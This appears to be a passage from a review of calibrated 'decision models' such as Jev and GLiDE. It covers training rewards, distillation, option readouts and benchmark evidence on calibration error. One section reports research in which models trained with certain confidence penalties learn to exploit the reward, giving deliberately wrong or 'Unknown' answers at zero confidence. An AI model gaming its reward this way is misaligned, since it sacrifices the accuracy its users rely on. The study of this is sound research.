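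Reinforcement learning can also produce calibrated probabilities with the right reward. In *Bongard*, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) derive one that works for a decision model. The model draws an answer at random from its own probabilities, and its reward is 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that answer. Suppose billing is right 80% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.95. When the model draws billing, the average reward is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, so training lowers the probability. At 0.60 the average reward is +0.20, so training raises it. The probability settles at 0.80, where the average reward is zero. They show that, on average, these updates are the same as training on the Brier score. They also warn that dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers, a common step in reinforcement learning, upsets this balance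 and pushes the top option's probability towards 1 again.

*SanSi* (2026) reports a test of this reward. After 200 steps of ordinary supervised training, the model learned only from whether its sampled answers were right, and its accuracy was not measurably lower than that of a model given supervised training throughout.

If the correct answer is known, there is little reason to train by sampling. Ding and colleagues point out that training directly on a proper scoring rule gives the same average correction without the noise from random draws, and they trained Bongard that way. Sampling helps when the feedback is incomplete. For example, a support desk might learn that billing sent a ticket back but not where it should have gone.

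TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Almeida contrasts it with training for human preference and training for verifiable correctness, and says it aims for calibrated answers on the kind of quick judgment Jev makes. The launch post also mentions a new architecture and a "parallel sampler". Tang and Zheng found no public account of the architecture, the training data or the reward. RLCD may use a Brier-style reward like Ding and colleagues', but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

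Several open projects have built their own versions. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) describes a stage after supervised training that is based on the Brier score. *Chinese Decision* (2026) combines cross-entropy with a reward made from several scoring rules. For ordered scales, both add a term that penalizes probability more heavily the further it is from the correct level. If a customer is calm, for example, probability on "Angry" is penalized more than probability on the level next to "Calm".

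None of this shows that an RLCD-style objective works better than plain cross-entropy. The developers of the Chinese Decision models didn't train a cross-entropy version of their larger models, so they couldn't measure what the extra reward contributed. Tang and Zheng describe a third-party replication with 0.6 billion parameters that scored about eight points higher than its untrained base on a measure that averages performance across classes. Using a larger untrained model raised the score by more.

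### When a model writes its own confidence

A chat model that writes an answer and then a confidence poses a different problem, because it can change one without the other. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward for this case called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons in writing, answers and states a confidence. It earns one point for a right answer, minus the squared penalty on its confidence.

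If the chosen answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, the reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, maximizing the reward does not require sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero. The expected penalty under an honest report is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is either 0 or 1.

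Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that training can lead models to exploit this loophole. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with different rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. With the Brier or logarithmic penalty alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets, and some models learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

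Even with a point for correctness, the reward can favor deliberately wrong answers if the penalty is too heavy. If the penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On such hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets a higher reward, namely zero. Tan and colleagues saw this pattern on the version of HotpotQA with some source documents removed.

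| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The double penalty did almost no harm on one of the mathematics sets but reduced accuracy on the other to nearly zero. A developer who tested it only on the first set could easily conclude that it was safe. The logarithmic penalty is even riskier because it has no upper limit, although Tan and colleagues found that scaling it down enough prevented the problem.

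Damani and colleagues got strong results with RLCR on the task they trained for, a version of HotpotQA that also had missing documents. After training for correctness alone, the model was 63.0% accurate, with a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same scores by claiming to be about 100% sure of every answer. RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 at almost the same accuracy, 62.1%. On six other question sets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.40 for the original model. Tan and colleagues likewise found that the correctness-only reward generally produced the most overconfident models.

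Decision models trained on their full list of probabilities don't have this loophole. Their answer is the option with the highest probability, so a model cannot choose a bad answer and separately report that it is bad.

### Learning from a model that reasons

GLiDE gets its probabilities mainly by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. One of the teachers is a version of the same base model that can write out its reasoning before answering. Allahyar and colleagues had it reason through about 135,000 questions and recorded the probability it then gave each option. The student is trained on these probabilities without the reasoning.

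The student's training target depends on how confident the teacher is before reasoning. If the teacher is at least 80% confident, the target is that direct answer. Otherwise, the target is the average of the teacher's probabilities before and after reasoning. For example, if the teacher gives three teams probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 before reasoning and 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01 after, the student's target is 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. Averaging makes the target less wrong when the teacher's reasoning leaves it nearly certain of the wrong team.

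The loss gives a weight of 0.3 to the correct label and 0.7 to matching the target, so the student can inherit a teacher's overconfidence. If billing is the correct label for 80% of some group of tickets but the target gives it a probability of 0.95, the loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.905. Allahyar and colleagues therefore check the targets used in the final stage of training against the correct labels and replace those where the combined teachers are wrong. The targets for "I don't know" depend instead on which questions the student itself seems able to answer, since the abilities of a larger or slower teacher would be a poor guide to when the student should abstain.

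Distillation can teach the student to recognise situations that the teacher had to work out. The teacher might reason that the double-charged customer wants to log in only to get an invoice, and after enough similar examples the student can learn that this combination usually means billing. But the student can't carry out a long new chain of reasoning. Adding up seven invoice lines and comparing the total with a limit in a contract requires intermediate results, which the student must compute within a fixed number of layers. Tang and Zheng report that decision models are weak at multi-step arithmetic, and suggest that one possible reason is the lack of intermediate steps.

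Even then, the student can learn to give suitably low confidence. Suppose the teacher's reasoning favours approval for half of a group of invoices and rejection for the other half, and the student can't distinguish the two halves in a single pass. Its best output is then a probability of about 0.50 for each answer. This works only if the teacher was unsure before reasoning. When the teacher is 90% confident without reasoning and wrong, the rule doesn't use the teacher's reasoning, and only the correct label can fix the error.

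It is hard to say how much the reasoning itself contributes. In a test with 125,000 examples, replacing plain labels with the teachers' probabilities raised accuracy on held-out questions from 88.4% to 89.2%. Allahyar and colleagues say this difference is within the variation between training runs. The teachers also included models that don't reason. Allahyar and colleagues also compare GLiDE with Drex Max, which has the same base model and the same two changes to its architecture. On the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public leaderboard with hidden questions, GLiDE scored 71.5 and Drex Max 66.6. Training must account for most of that gap, but the two models differ in much more than distillation. A Drex Max model was slightly ahead on the latest two versions of another leaderboard, run by the company Artificial Analysis.

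A later version of GLiDE runs 24 of its middle layers twice, which adds computation without generating any text. This improved its scores on two held-out sets by 0.7 and 0.6 points, but running the layers three times was worse than running them twice.

### Dedicated readouts against ordinary option probabilities

A company that already has a good language model could skip the special readout and use the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. To measure what it would lose, researchers have to compare both methods on the same base model with the same training. Tang and Zheng found that only five of the 27 early papers that evaluated a model included ordinary option probabilities as a baseline.

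The most thorough comparison, by Rastogi, covers five readouts on one small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same 15 training sources. The simplest method adds no parameters and uses the language model's own scores for the letters, while the largest readout adds 27 million. On new questions from the training sources, all five had between 81.3% and 82.0% accuracy. On five sources that none of the models had trained on, the simplest method was the best at 79.4%, and the others ranged from 76.1% to 78.0%.

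That lead is less general than it looks, because all of it came from one reading test whose options are labeled A to D, a format that probably appears many times in language models' original training text. When Rastogi replaced the letters with symbols at test time, accuracy fell from 76% to 59%, below the 66% of a small dedicated readout that doesn't use letters.

Other comparisons also found little or no difference between methods. Tang and Zheng describe a study by Yu and Yao in which a dedicated readout and ordinary letter probabilities both averaged 76.1% accuracy. In another, by Ren and colleagues, a purpose-trained decision model separated scam calls from ordinary ones slightly better than a model trained to write its answer, with an AUROC of 0.972 against 0.950. The two models had the same calibration error once each had a fitted temperature. *Our Own Jev* (2026) found no measurable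 benefit from training the letter readout, but its test of 111 items was too small to detect a modest benefit.

A readout can still affect how a model behaves outside its usual conditions. In Yu and Yao's study, a readout trained on questions with up to four options did much worse when given eight. Letting tokens look ahead, as GLiDE does, doesn't always help either. In Rastogi's experiments, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6 points on familiar sources and by more on new ones. GLiDE's developers saw a small gain, but they retrained all the model's weights, whereas Rastogi trained a small set of added weights and didn't test whether longer training would close the gap.

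The choice of base model mattered far more than any of this. In Rastogi's tests, moving from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy by four points on familiar sources and eleven on new ones. A developer whose current model exposes its option probabilities should therefore test those probabilities first, since a decision model built on a weaker base could easily be less accurate.

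## How well the stated confidence matches accuracy

TypeSafe promised calibrated probabilities with every answer in its launch post. Nine days later, Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argued that the promise can't hold in general, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. A model can be calibrated on TypeSafe's data and miscalibrated on a customer's. Two companies that send Jev the same text and question get the same probability, even when the correct probability differs between them.

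### One model, two firms

Suppose two shops use the same model to judge whether a customer wants a refund. At both shops, 30% of the customers who want a refund write only "There's a problem with my order", and so do 10% of everyone else. All other messages are clear. The shops differ only in the share of customers who want a refund.

| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
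| Refund requests | 250 | 100 |
| Vague messages from customers who want a refund | 75 | 30 |
| Vague messages from other customers | 75 | 90 |
| Share of vague messages that are refund requests | 50% | 25% |

The model has to return the same number for the vague message at both shops, because nothing in the text shows which shop received it. A confidence of 0.50 is calibrated at the first shop but double the correct value at the second, while 0.375 is off by 12.5 percentage points at both. Molas is therefore right that one model can't be calibrated for everybody, however well its developer trains it.

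The post's title is stronger than its argument supports. The model may well be calibrated at the first shop, and the argument doesn't establish how large the error is at the second. Only 120 of the second shop's 1,000 messages are vague. If the model is certain and right about the rest, an error of 25 points on those 120 adds 3 points to the ECE.

The best reply to Molas is that a model trained on a wide range of material may make only small errors on most customers' data, because most texts are clear enough that the base rate makes little difference. A shop can also state its own base rate in the request, so that the two shops no longer send the same input.

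On clear text, Jev's average probability of "yes" closely matches the true share of "yes" cases. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) generated artificial support tickets that made plain whether each customer was angry, then asked Jev whether they were. With the share of angry customers set to 20%, 50% and 80%, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77, and its accuracy was 100% each time. Across the same range, the average for the English version of Laya, an open model, rose only from 0.14 to 0.36, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

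Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev on harder material, using five public datasets of real text that people had labelled. They redrew each test set with different class frequencies and measured how much calibration error grew for Jev and for DeBERTa, a smaller model that they had trained on each task's own examples. Over 50 fixed changes in the frequencies, Jev's error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one dataset, sentences from financial news, where the difference was 1.7 points. Over a wider set of 2,000 changes, the average difference was at most one point on every dataset.

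But Jev had much larger errors before anyone changed the frequencies. Its ECE was at most 0.020 on requests to a digital assistant, 0.095 on the financial sentences and 0.279 on hate speech. On hate speech, Jev was at least 90% confident about 45.5% of the posts but was right about only 67.4% of those.

Base rates therefore seem to be the smaller part of the problem, and the labels may matter more. Whether a post counts as hateful or merely offensive depends on the annotators' criteria, which a general model doesn't have unless the request explains them. The same difficulty arises in search, where people decide how closely a document must match a query to count as relevant. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared the probabilities of Jev and several other models with the judgments of professional assessors, and none of the models was calibrated. A two-parameter correction fitted on one year's test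 collection removed much of the error and also worked on a later collection. This supports Molas's advice to treat Jev's outputs as scores that rank cases well and to recalibrate them with a few hundred labelled examples.

### When the request contains the probability

Molas also mentions an example posted on social media in which Jev gave a probability of 0.92 that a fair coin would land heads. Differences between customers cannot explain this failure.

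Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested this systematically with 92 problems presented in 365 ways. Each request contains enough information to work out the exact probability of an event. Some requests state the probability outright, and others require a calculation, such as applying Bayes' rule. Porcedda asked Jev about each event as a yes/no question, as a choice between "True" and "False", and as a ten-level scale from "Completely false" to "Completely true".

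On average, the yes/no probabilities were 0.08 away from the true value, the scale's expected level was 0.11 away, and the choice probabilities were 0.24 away. The choice probabilities were usually far too high when the event was more likely than not. A program that needs the chance of an event should therefore use the yes/no question, even though a choice between "True" and "False" looks equivalent.

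Porcedda suggests that Jev internally gives some probability to a third value, "uncertain", and that the choice format drops it and rescales the other two. A formula based on this idea halves the average error of the choice probabilities, to 0.12, so it is a useful correction for such questions. But many other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, and TypeSafe hasn't published enough about Jev to tell them apart.

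### The Texas crash reports

Police in Texas write more than half a million crash narratives a year. The narratives often include details that the report form has no field for, such as a driver having a seizure. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) turned 195,857 of these narratives into data by having Jev answer 27 questions about them, for about 15 cents per thousand. They then compared Jev's probabilities with 2,416 blinded human judgments of what the narratives said.

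Jev's probabilities ranked the narratives well but were too high overall. According to Tang and Zheng, they averaged 4.8%, while people judged that the events appeared in 2.7% of cases. An agency that added up the probabilities to estimate the number of such crashes would have overestimated it by 78%.

The calibration slope was 1.63. To calculate it, we convert each stated probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and use logistic regression to estimate how fast the true log-odds change as the stated log-odds change. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher slope means the stated probabilities are too close to 0.5. For example, if the regression's intercept were zero, a slope of 1.63 would mean events rated at 0.20 happen 9% of the time and events rated at 0.80 happen 91% of the time. Most events in crash reports are rare, so most of the stated probabilities are low, and a low probability that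 is too close to 0.5 is too high.

Rounding makes this worse. Jev's answers in this study had two decimals and never went below 0.01, so if something appears in one narrative in a thousand, even an answer of 0.01 is ten times too high.

When Rafe and Das recalibrated the probabilities using the human labels, the calibration error fell by a factor of 3.3. They also ran two frontier language models on the same records, and only one of the two was calibrated without adjustment. They conclude that calibration has to be checked for each model rather than inferred from its type.

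Measured accuracy also depends on what the model's answers are compared with. Rafe and Das also compared Jev's answers with the form fields that officers had filled in. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, this comparison understated how faithfully Jev had read the narratives by a median of 0.26. Officers often describe a factor in the narrative but leave it off the form, so a test against the form counts Jev's correct answer as an error. A test against the support desk's old ticket records can go wrong in the same way.

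### Overconfident on one benchmark, underconfident on another

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) provide the most favourable evidence for TypeSafe's claim in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They sent Jev 346,009 requests based on 37 public datasets, for less than $10. They wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. On the 22 datasets where Jev chose among options, the ECE was 0.028 over all answers together, and at most 0.05 on 14 of the 22. When Jev was miscalibrated, it was almost always overconfident, mostly where its accuracy was low. Calibration was worst on a test of naming the emotion in a short text, where accuracy was 58.5% and the ECE was 0.279.

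When a request contained a single yes/no question, Jev's average probability of "yes" was slightly too low, at 46.5%, while the correct answer was "yes" 51.8% of the time. When a request asked about many labels at once, such as whether a comment expressed each of 28 emotions, the average was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the correct answers were "yes". Jev answers each question separately, so it can't use the fact that a comment rarely expresses more than one or two emotions.

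Sharma and colleagues found that Jev was mostly underconfident on their benchmark of artificial tickets, emails and logs, whose correct labels follow from a rule in the question. For instance, a ticket's priority is zero to two points for urgency, plus one if the customer is angry and another if they have a premium account. Jev got about 87% of the priorities right and was underconfident at every level of confidence. It was also underconfident on the other ticket and phishing questions, but overconfident on one question about harmful requests to chatbots.

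Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero on a finite test, so Sharma and colleagues also corrected for chance. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences to estimate its average ECE, called the noise floor, and divided the measured ECE by it. A ratio of up to about 1.5 can arise by chance. Jev's ratio was 2.2 on ticket priority and 4.3 on detecting phishing emails. For the support desk's hundred checked tickets, the noise floor is about 0.047, so the measured ECE of 0.065 gives a ratio of only 1.4.

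Both studies used the same version of Jev, and the difference in labels probably explains part of the disagreement. The emotion labels in Deußer and colleagues' worst case come from hashtags, and many of them are doubtful. If one label in ten is wrong, a model that states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time will match the labels less often than that and look overconfident. Rule-based labels don't have this problem, but they can make questions so easy that Jev gets every one right, and then any confidence below 100% counts as underconfidence. Easy questions can't be the whole explanation, because Jev was also underconfident about ticket priority, where it made many mistakes.

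Small differences in set-up also affect measured calibration. Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.138 for Jev on 970 financial sentences, while Iqbal and colleagues measured 0.095 using the same version and the same sentences. Iqbal and colleagues found that repeating identical requests changed the ECE by at most 0.012, so the difference probably comes from how each team worded its request.

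Deußer and colleagues also give a reason to distrust results on well-known benchmarks. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Jev was 94.3% accurate in subjects that need calculation and 91.3% accurate in the others. Two open models did much worse on the calculation subjects, as expected of models that answer in a single pass. The most plausible explanation for Jev's high calculation score is that its training data included MMLU questions, although this can't be confirmed from outside. If it did, Jev's accuracy and calibration may be better on such benchmarks than on a company's own data.

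### How pooling hides errors

In their study of misaligned behaviour in AI systems, Guo and colleagues found that Jev had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047 when all test sets were pooled, but a median of 0.168 on single test sets. Jev's average probability missed the base rate of each test set, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in the pooled figure.

A pooled ECE also gives the most weight to the largest datasets. In Deußer and colleagues' study, three datasets supply 63% of the pooled choice answers, and Jev did well on them. If each of the 22 datasets counts equally, the average ECE is 0.061, compared with 0.028 when the answers are pooled.

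The choice of summary can affect whether one model looks better calibrated than another. Deußer and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on the same requests and read the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers. On the pooled choice answers, its ECE was 0.063, more than twice Jev's. Averaged over the 33 datasets with choice or yes/no questions, the two models' ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.075 for Qwen and 0.074 for Jev. For someone with a single task, the result on the most similar dataset is a better guide than either summary.

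### Comparison with general language models

Almeida writes in the launch post that language models "tend to be overconfident and inconsistent" when a user asks for their confidence. The evidence supports this for only some models and some ways of getting the confidence figure.

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven published political-science studies with Jev, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets, classifying terrorist attacks and deciding which of two European parties is further to the right. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on all eight tasks where they compared calibration. Qwen was about as well calibrated as Jev when human coding was the standard.

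GPT-6 Luna's probability was below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74% of the party comparisons, compared with 16% for Qwen. OpenAI returns no more than the five most probable tokens at each position, so some levels of a nine-point scale get no probability. It returns no token probabilities when GPT-6 Luna reasons before answering.

GPT-6 Luna is also the model behind OpenAI's Decisions API, but there it seems to be underconfident. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested decision models on choices that AI agents face during a task. OpenAI's service was one of three systems whose confidence averaged about 0.66, while their accuracies ranged from 70% to 79%. Their calibration errors were between 8.8% and 11.9%. The service's separate "confidence" field gave even lower values, with a calibration error of 13.9%. The tasks differ from those the political scientists used, so the comparison is loose,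 but a developer can't assume that two interfaces to the same model need the same correction.

Other tests of option probabilities support the same conclusion as Denney and DiGiuseppe's. Google's open Gemma models were badly overconfident in three of them. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, for example, a Gemma model had an average confidence of 98% but an accuracy of 79%. In the same test, Perplexity's Decider had a calibration error of 8.2%, close to that of an ordinary Qwen model, so models can evidently give reasonable probabilities without being trained to make decisions.

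Calibration is also mixed when language models write their confidence as text. Tang and Zheng describe a study by Ibrahim and Zaki of labelling texts for social science. Jev was better calibrated than the written confidence of most language models, but the best three beat it, and some cheap ones did too once they had a fitted temperature. On a task about empathy, Jev was highly confident but did little better than always guessing the most common label. Reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Denney and DiGiuseppe review 2025 work by Mei and colleagues in which reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

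*General Decision Models* (2026) reports the broadest comparison, with 11,257 questions from 36 datasets. The strongest decision models were better calibrated than every language model tested.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII-Decision-27B | decision model | 79.2% | 1.5% |
| Jev | decision model | 78.4% | 5.3% |
| Intern-Decision-2B | decision model | 55.7% | 2.1% |
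| GLM-5.3-Flash, high reasoning | language model | 80.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | language model | 61.4% | 25.3% |

The team behind the benchmark also built the SII model at the top of the table, so that result needs independent confirmation. Jev and the reasoning model differ by only 2.5 points, far less than the two language models do. Intern-Decision-2B has a lower calibration error than Jev but is wrong almost half the time. It would be a poor choice for a support desk that wants to file most tickets automatically, because a well-calibrated model with low accuracy reports low confidence on most tickets, and the desk would have to send those to a person.

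### The Hugging Face Decision Index

The maintainers of the Hugging Face Decision Index run the scoring themselves on hidden questions, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. Edition 0.4.1 (22 October 2026) reports calibration errors, which Allahyar and colleagues reproduce in their paper on GLiDE.

| Model | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| GLiDE V1.2 | 2.0% |
| mammoth-1 | 4.1% |
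| Jeffan-31B | 4.7% |
| d3-turbo v1.1 | 5.2% |
| Decider v1.2 | 5.5% |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.0% |

GLiDE's developers chose which of the index's 225 models to report, and the other four open models are the ones that came closest to GLiDE's overall score. The later GLiDE 27B, which runs some of its layers twice, had a calibration error of 2.1% on the index, so its accuracy improved without its calibration getting worse.

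Jev's calibration error of 8.0% is somewhat worse than its average in other tests. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) measured a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.6% for Jev on six public datasets, and 6.2% for one of the paper's own open models. That difference is too small to matter given how much Jev's answers vary between runs. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Jev's calibration error was 6.8%.

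These averages are close together, mostly between 5% and 8%, but Jev's error on single datasets ranges from 0.3% for identifying the language of a text to 27.9% for emotions and hate speech. An average of 8% is therefore a poor guide to the error a particular company will see. It also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. At a support desk, a model with an error of 8 points might send too many tickets to the wrong team if it is overconfident, or leave staff to read tickets it could have filed correctly if it is underconfident.

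### The audit of 28 papers

Tang and Zheng read all 28 of the early papers in full for their audit. Language-model tools helped extract the results, and every number used in the audit was checked against the original text in a separate pass.

Evaluations of Jev found clear savings in time and cost, but claims that it was as accurate as larger models often came from tests that nearly every strong model passes. On one of these, Jev and five of the eleven language-model configurations compared with it scored 100 out of 100. Jev fell behind on harder tests, including JudgeBench, which asks a model to pick the better of two responses and on which Jev was 14.6 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. Easy tests are also of little use for checking calibration, because if a model makes no mistakes, there are no wrong answers on which to measure its confidence.

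Tang and Zheng turned the weaknesses they saw into a 14-item checklist for future studies. They could score nine of the items. The counts below exclude unclear cases and papers to which the item doesn't apply.

| What a study should include | Papers that did |
|---|---|
| A comparison with an ordinary language model's option probabilities | 5 of 26 |
| A comparison with a cheap text-writing model in the same role, if uncertain cases go to a stronger model | 1 of 5 |
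| A comparison with a model trained on the task, if there are enough labels | 7 of 13 |
| A check of individual answers when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 |
| A test of whether renaming the options changes the answers | 1 of 27 |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| A measure of calibration, if the study relies on the probabilities | 13 of 17 |
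| Thresholds chosen without using the test data | 7 of 7 |
| Response times with and without caching (reuse of stored answers) | 3 of 20 |

The other five items are the spread between models on the test, where the data and labels came from, the exact model version and date, any choices made after seeing the test results, and the accuracy of the most confident answers on each task. The last item would show a problem like the one on the empathy task, which an average over several tasks can hide.

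Thirteen of the 17 papers met the calibration criterion, but the criterion is lenient. A paper meets it by reporting any standard measure, so Guo and colleagues' pooled figure of 0.047 would have been enough even without the median of 0.168. A stricter criterion would require the error on each task, its direction and the noise floor.

The audit's main limitation is its date, because all the studies of Jev covered essentially one version within about a week. Tang and Zheng list calibration under changed conditions as an open problem. Iqbal and colleagues have since addressed part of it by varying the class frequencies, but in real use the messages and the model also change. The Decision Index's figure for Jev 1.14 doesn't show whether calibration has improved or worsened since 1.13, because the earlier studies used different questions. A company can check this for its own task by rerunning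 a fixed set of labelled cases whenever the vendor releases a new version.

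## Confident errors that average calibration does not show

A model can be well calibrated on average and still make the same confident mistake every time a particular situation comes up. Suppose the support desk's model answers 1,000 tickets with a confidence of 0.95 each and gets 950 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. The 50 it gets wrong are the 50 that came through a partner's app, which puts the heading "Technical error report" above every message. These tickets are about billing, but the model sends them all to technical support.

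The ECE is zero whether the 50 errors are unrelated or all come from the app. If errors were random, ten app tickets in a row would all go wrong about once in ten trillion times. In this case they always do, and a customer who writes again through the app gets the same result. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because the wrong answers have the same confidence as the right ones, and a second model may make the same mistake. But because the errors share a cause, the desk can fix all 50 by deleting the heading, if somebody notices it.

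An average can also look good because easy cases outnumber the rest. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested Jev, Liquid's d1 and OpenAI's decision service on three tasks: choosing software tools for a request, choosing the passages that support an answer (HotpotQA), and choosing which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. In one test, Munot asked a separate yes/no question about each option. Most options were plainly wrong, so between 46% and 78% of the answers gave "yes" a probability of 0.1 or less. The ECE was 3 to 9 percentage points over all the answers, and 8 to 18 points when those low-probability answers were excluded. For Jev on HotpotQA, it rose from 4 to 12 points. Thresholds are usually set above 0.1, in the range where the calibration error is larger.

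### Chance events

A fair die is a convenient test of stated confidence because anyone can work out the right probability. In 400 trials of a die question, Jev gave the face it chose an average probability of 82.9% and was right 19.0% of the time. The newsletter issue *The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026) put both figures, rounded, in its title. The low accuracy is expected, since any guess about a fair die has a one in six chance (16.7%) of being right, and luck can easily account for the other two points. But Jev's stated confidence was about five times too high.

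Other tests of chance events gave similar results. Munot cites a blog post by Liu in which Jev gave unequal probabilities to the six faces of a fair die. Ding and colleagues, who developed a rival model, asked 18 questions about fair chances, such as coin flips and card suits, and Jev gave "heads" a probability of 0.80. Several chat models answered "heads" 40 times out of 40, but they named a side without giving a probability.

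*General Decision Models* tested Jev on 100 questions whose outcomes were not equally likely, each with a distribution that the researchers could calculate exactly. The most likely outcome had a true probability of 35.6% on average, but Jev gave it 89.4%. These answers would work well in a program that uses only the most likely outcome, but a program with a confidence cut-off of 0.75 would accept many of them, even though the best possible answer is wrong almost two times in three.

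The die test shows that Jev can return a high probability when the request contains no reason to prefer any option. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because all four hundred trials used the same question, and few support tickets ask for a prediction of a random event. If one ticket in a hundred were like the die question, those tickets would add at most about 0.6 percentage points to the desk's ECE, so they would not stand out in an average. The form of the question also matters. In Porcedda's tests, described earlier, Jev's yes/no answers about chance events were much closer to the true probabilities than its choices between "True" and "False".

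Ties are a more realistic case. Munot gave the models lists of five identical copies of a correct option that differed only in their random codes and positions, so each copy should have received 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, 37 to 77 for d1 and 51 to 79 for OpenAI's service. OpenAI's service gave 0.82 to the first of five copies of a passage about Shirley Temple. Any choice among identical copies is correct, but a program that treated 0.82 as a clear preference would be mistaken. A company that used such a model to divide jobs among equally qualified contractors might give nearly all the jobs to whoever was listed first.

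Forecasts fall between dice and support tickets because the evidence partly determines the answer. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, showed Jev the last 24 values of monthly data series and asked whether the next value would be higher than the last. Jev was right in 54.0% of 1,800 cases. Always answering "higher" would have been right in 52.2%, and a standard statistical forecasting method was right in 67.3%. Still, Jev was right in 76 of the 100 cases where it was most confident, so its confidence was somewhat informative even on a task it did badly.

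### The names of the options

In a decision API, an option can have both a name and a definition, and the model reads them together. Suppose the support desk offers two options for each ticket: "yes", defined as "the customer needs a person", and "no", defined as "an automatic reply is enough". If a programmer swaps the names but not the definitions, the model should now answer "no" for a customer who needs a person, because that is how "no" is now defined.

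*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tested this kind of swap on Jev and two open models. Exchanging the names "yes" and "no" across otherwise identical options lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Fitting a temperature to the yes/no probabilities can't repair this, because it rescales them without changing their order.

Random variation is far too small to explain the result. Tang and Zheng report that at most 1.33% of Jev's decisions changed between two identical runs on 300 questions. They also report that, among the open models, changing the yes/no names reversed 76.9% of Laya's decisions and 19.5% of Open-Jev's. Laya scores each option from a single marker token placed beside it, while Open-Jev averages over all the tokens in the name and the definition. That may be why the name has less influence on Open-Jev, but nobody has tested this explanation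 separately from the other differences between the models.

The software's usual checks can't catch the problem, because every answer is still one of the permitted options. The rate of invalid answers stays at zero even when the swap has reversed the decision.

Programmers can accidentally give an answer a name that means the opposite of its definition. For example, a company may have a rule that runs an agent's command whenever the answer is "yes". Someone may later reuse that rule with the question "Is this command dangerous?" and define "yes" as "safe to run". Calibration measured with one set of answer names is weak evidence of calibration with another. Almost none of the early papers in Tang and Zheng's audit checked for this problem, although the check only requires running the same labelled cases again with neutral names, such as "first" and "second", and seeing which answers change.

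### Answers that contradict one another

The probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is not true should add up to one. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether Jev's answers follow this rule and several similar ones. The test used 100 pairs of sentences, where the question was whether the second followed from the first, and 60 medical research questions with passages from the relevant study. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, and the instructions stated that exactly one applied.

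The test used ten questions for each item, each sent to Jev in a separate request. For each of the three labels, one question asked whether the label applied, one whether it did not, and one whether the answer was one of the other two. The tenth question asked Jev to choose among all three labels. The rules of probability link the ten answers, so the test does not require knowing the correct label.

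| Check | Value if coherent | Jev's average |
|---|---|---|
| "It is X" plus "it is not X" | 1 | 0.064 away from 1 |
| Sum of the three "it is X" answers | 1 | 1.14 |
| "It is Y or Z" minus the separate answers for Y and Z | 0 | −0.137 |
| Difference between the yes/no and choice probabilities for a label | 0 | 0.091 |

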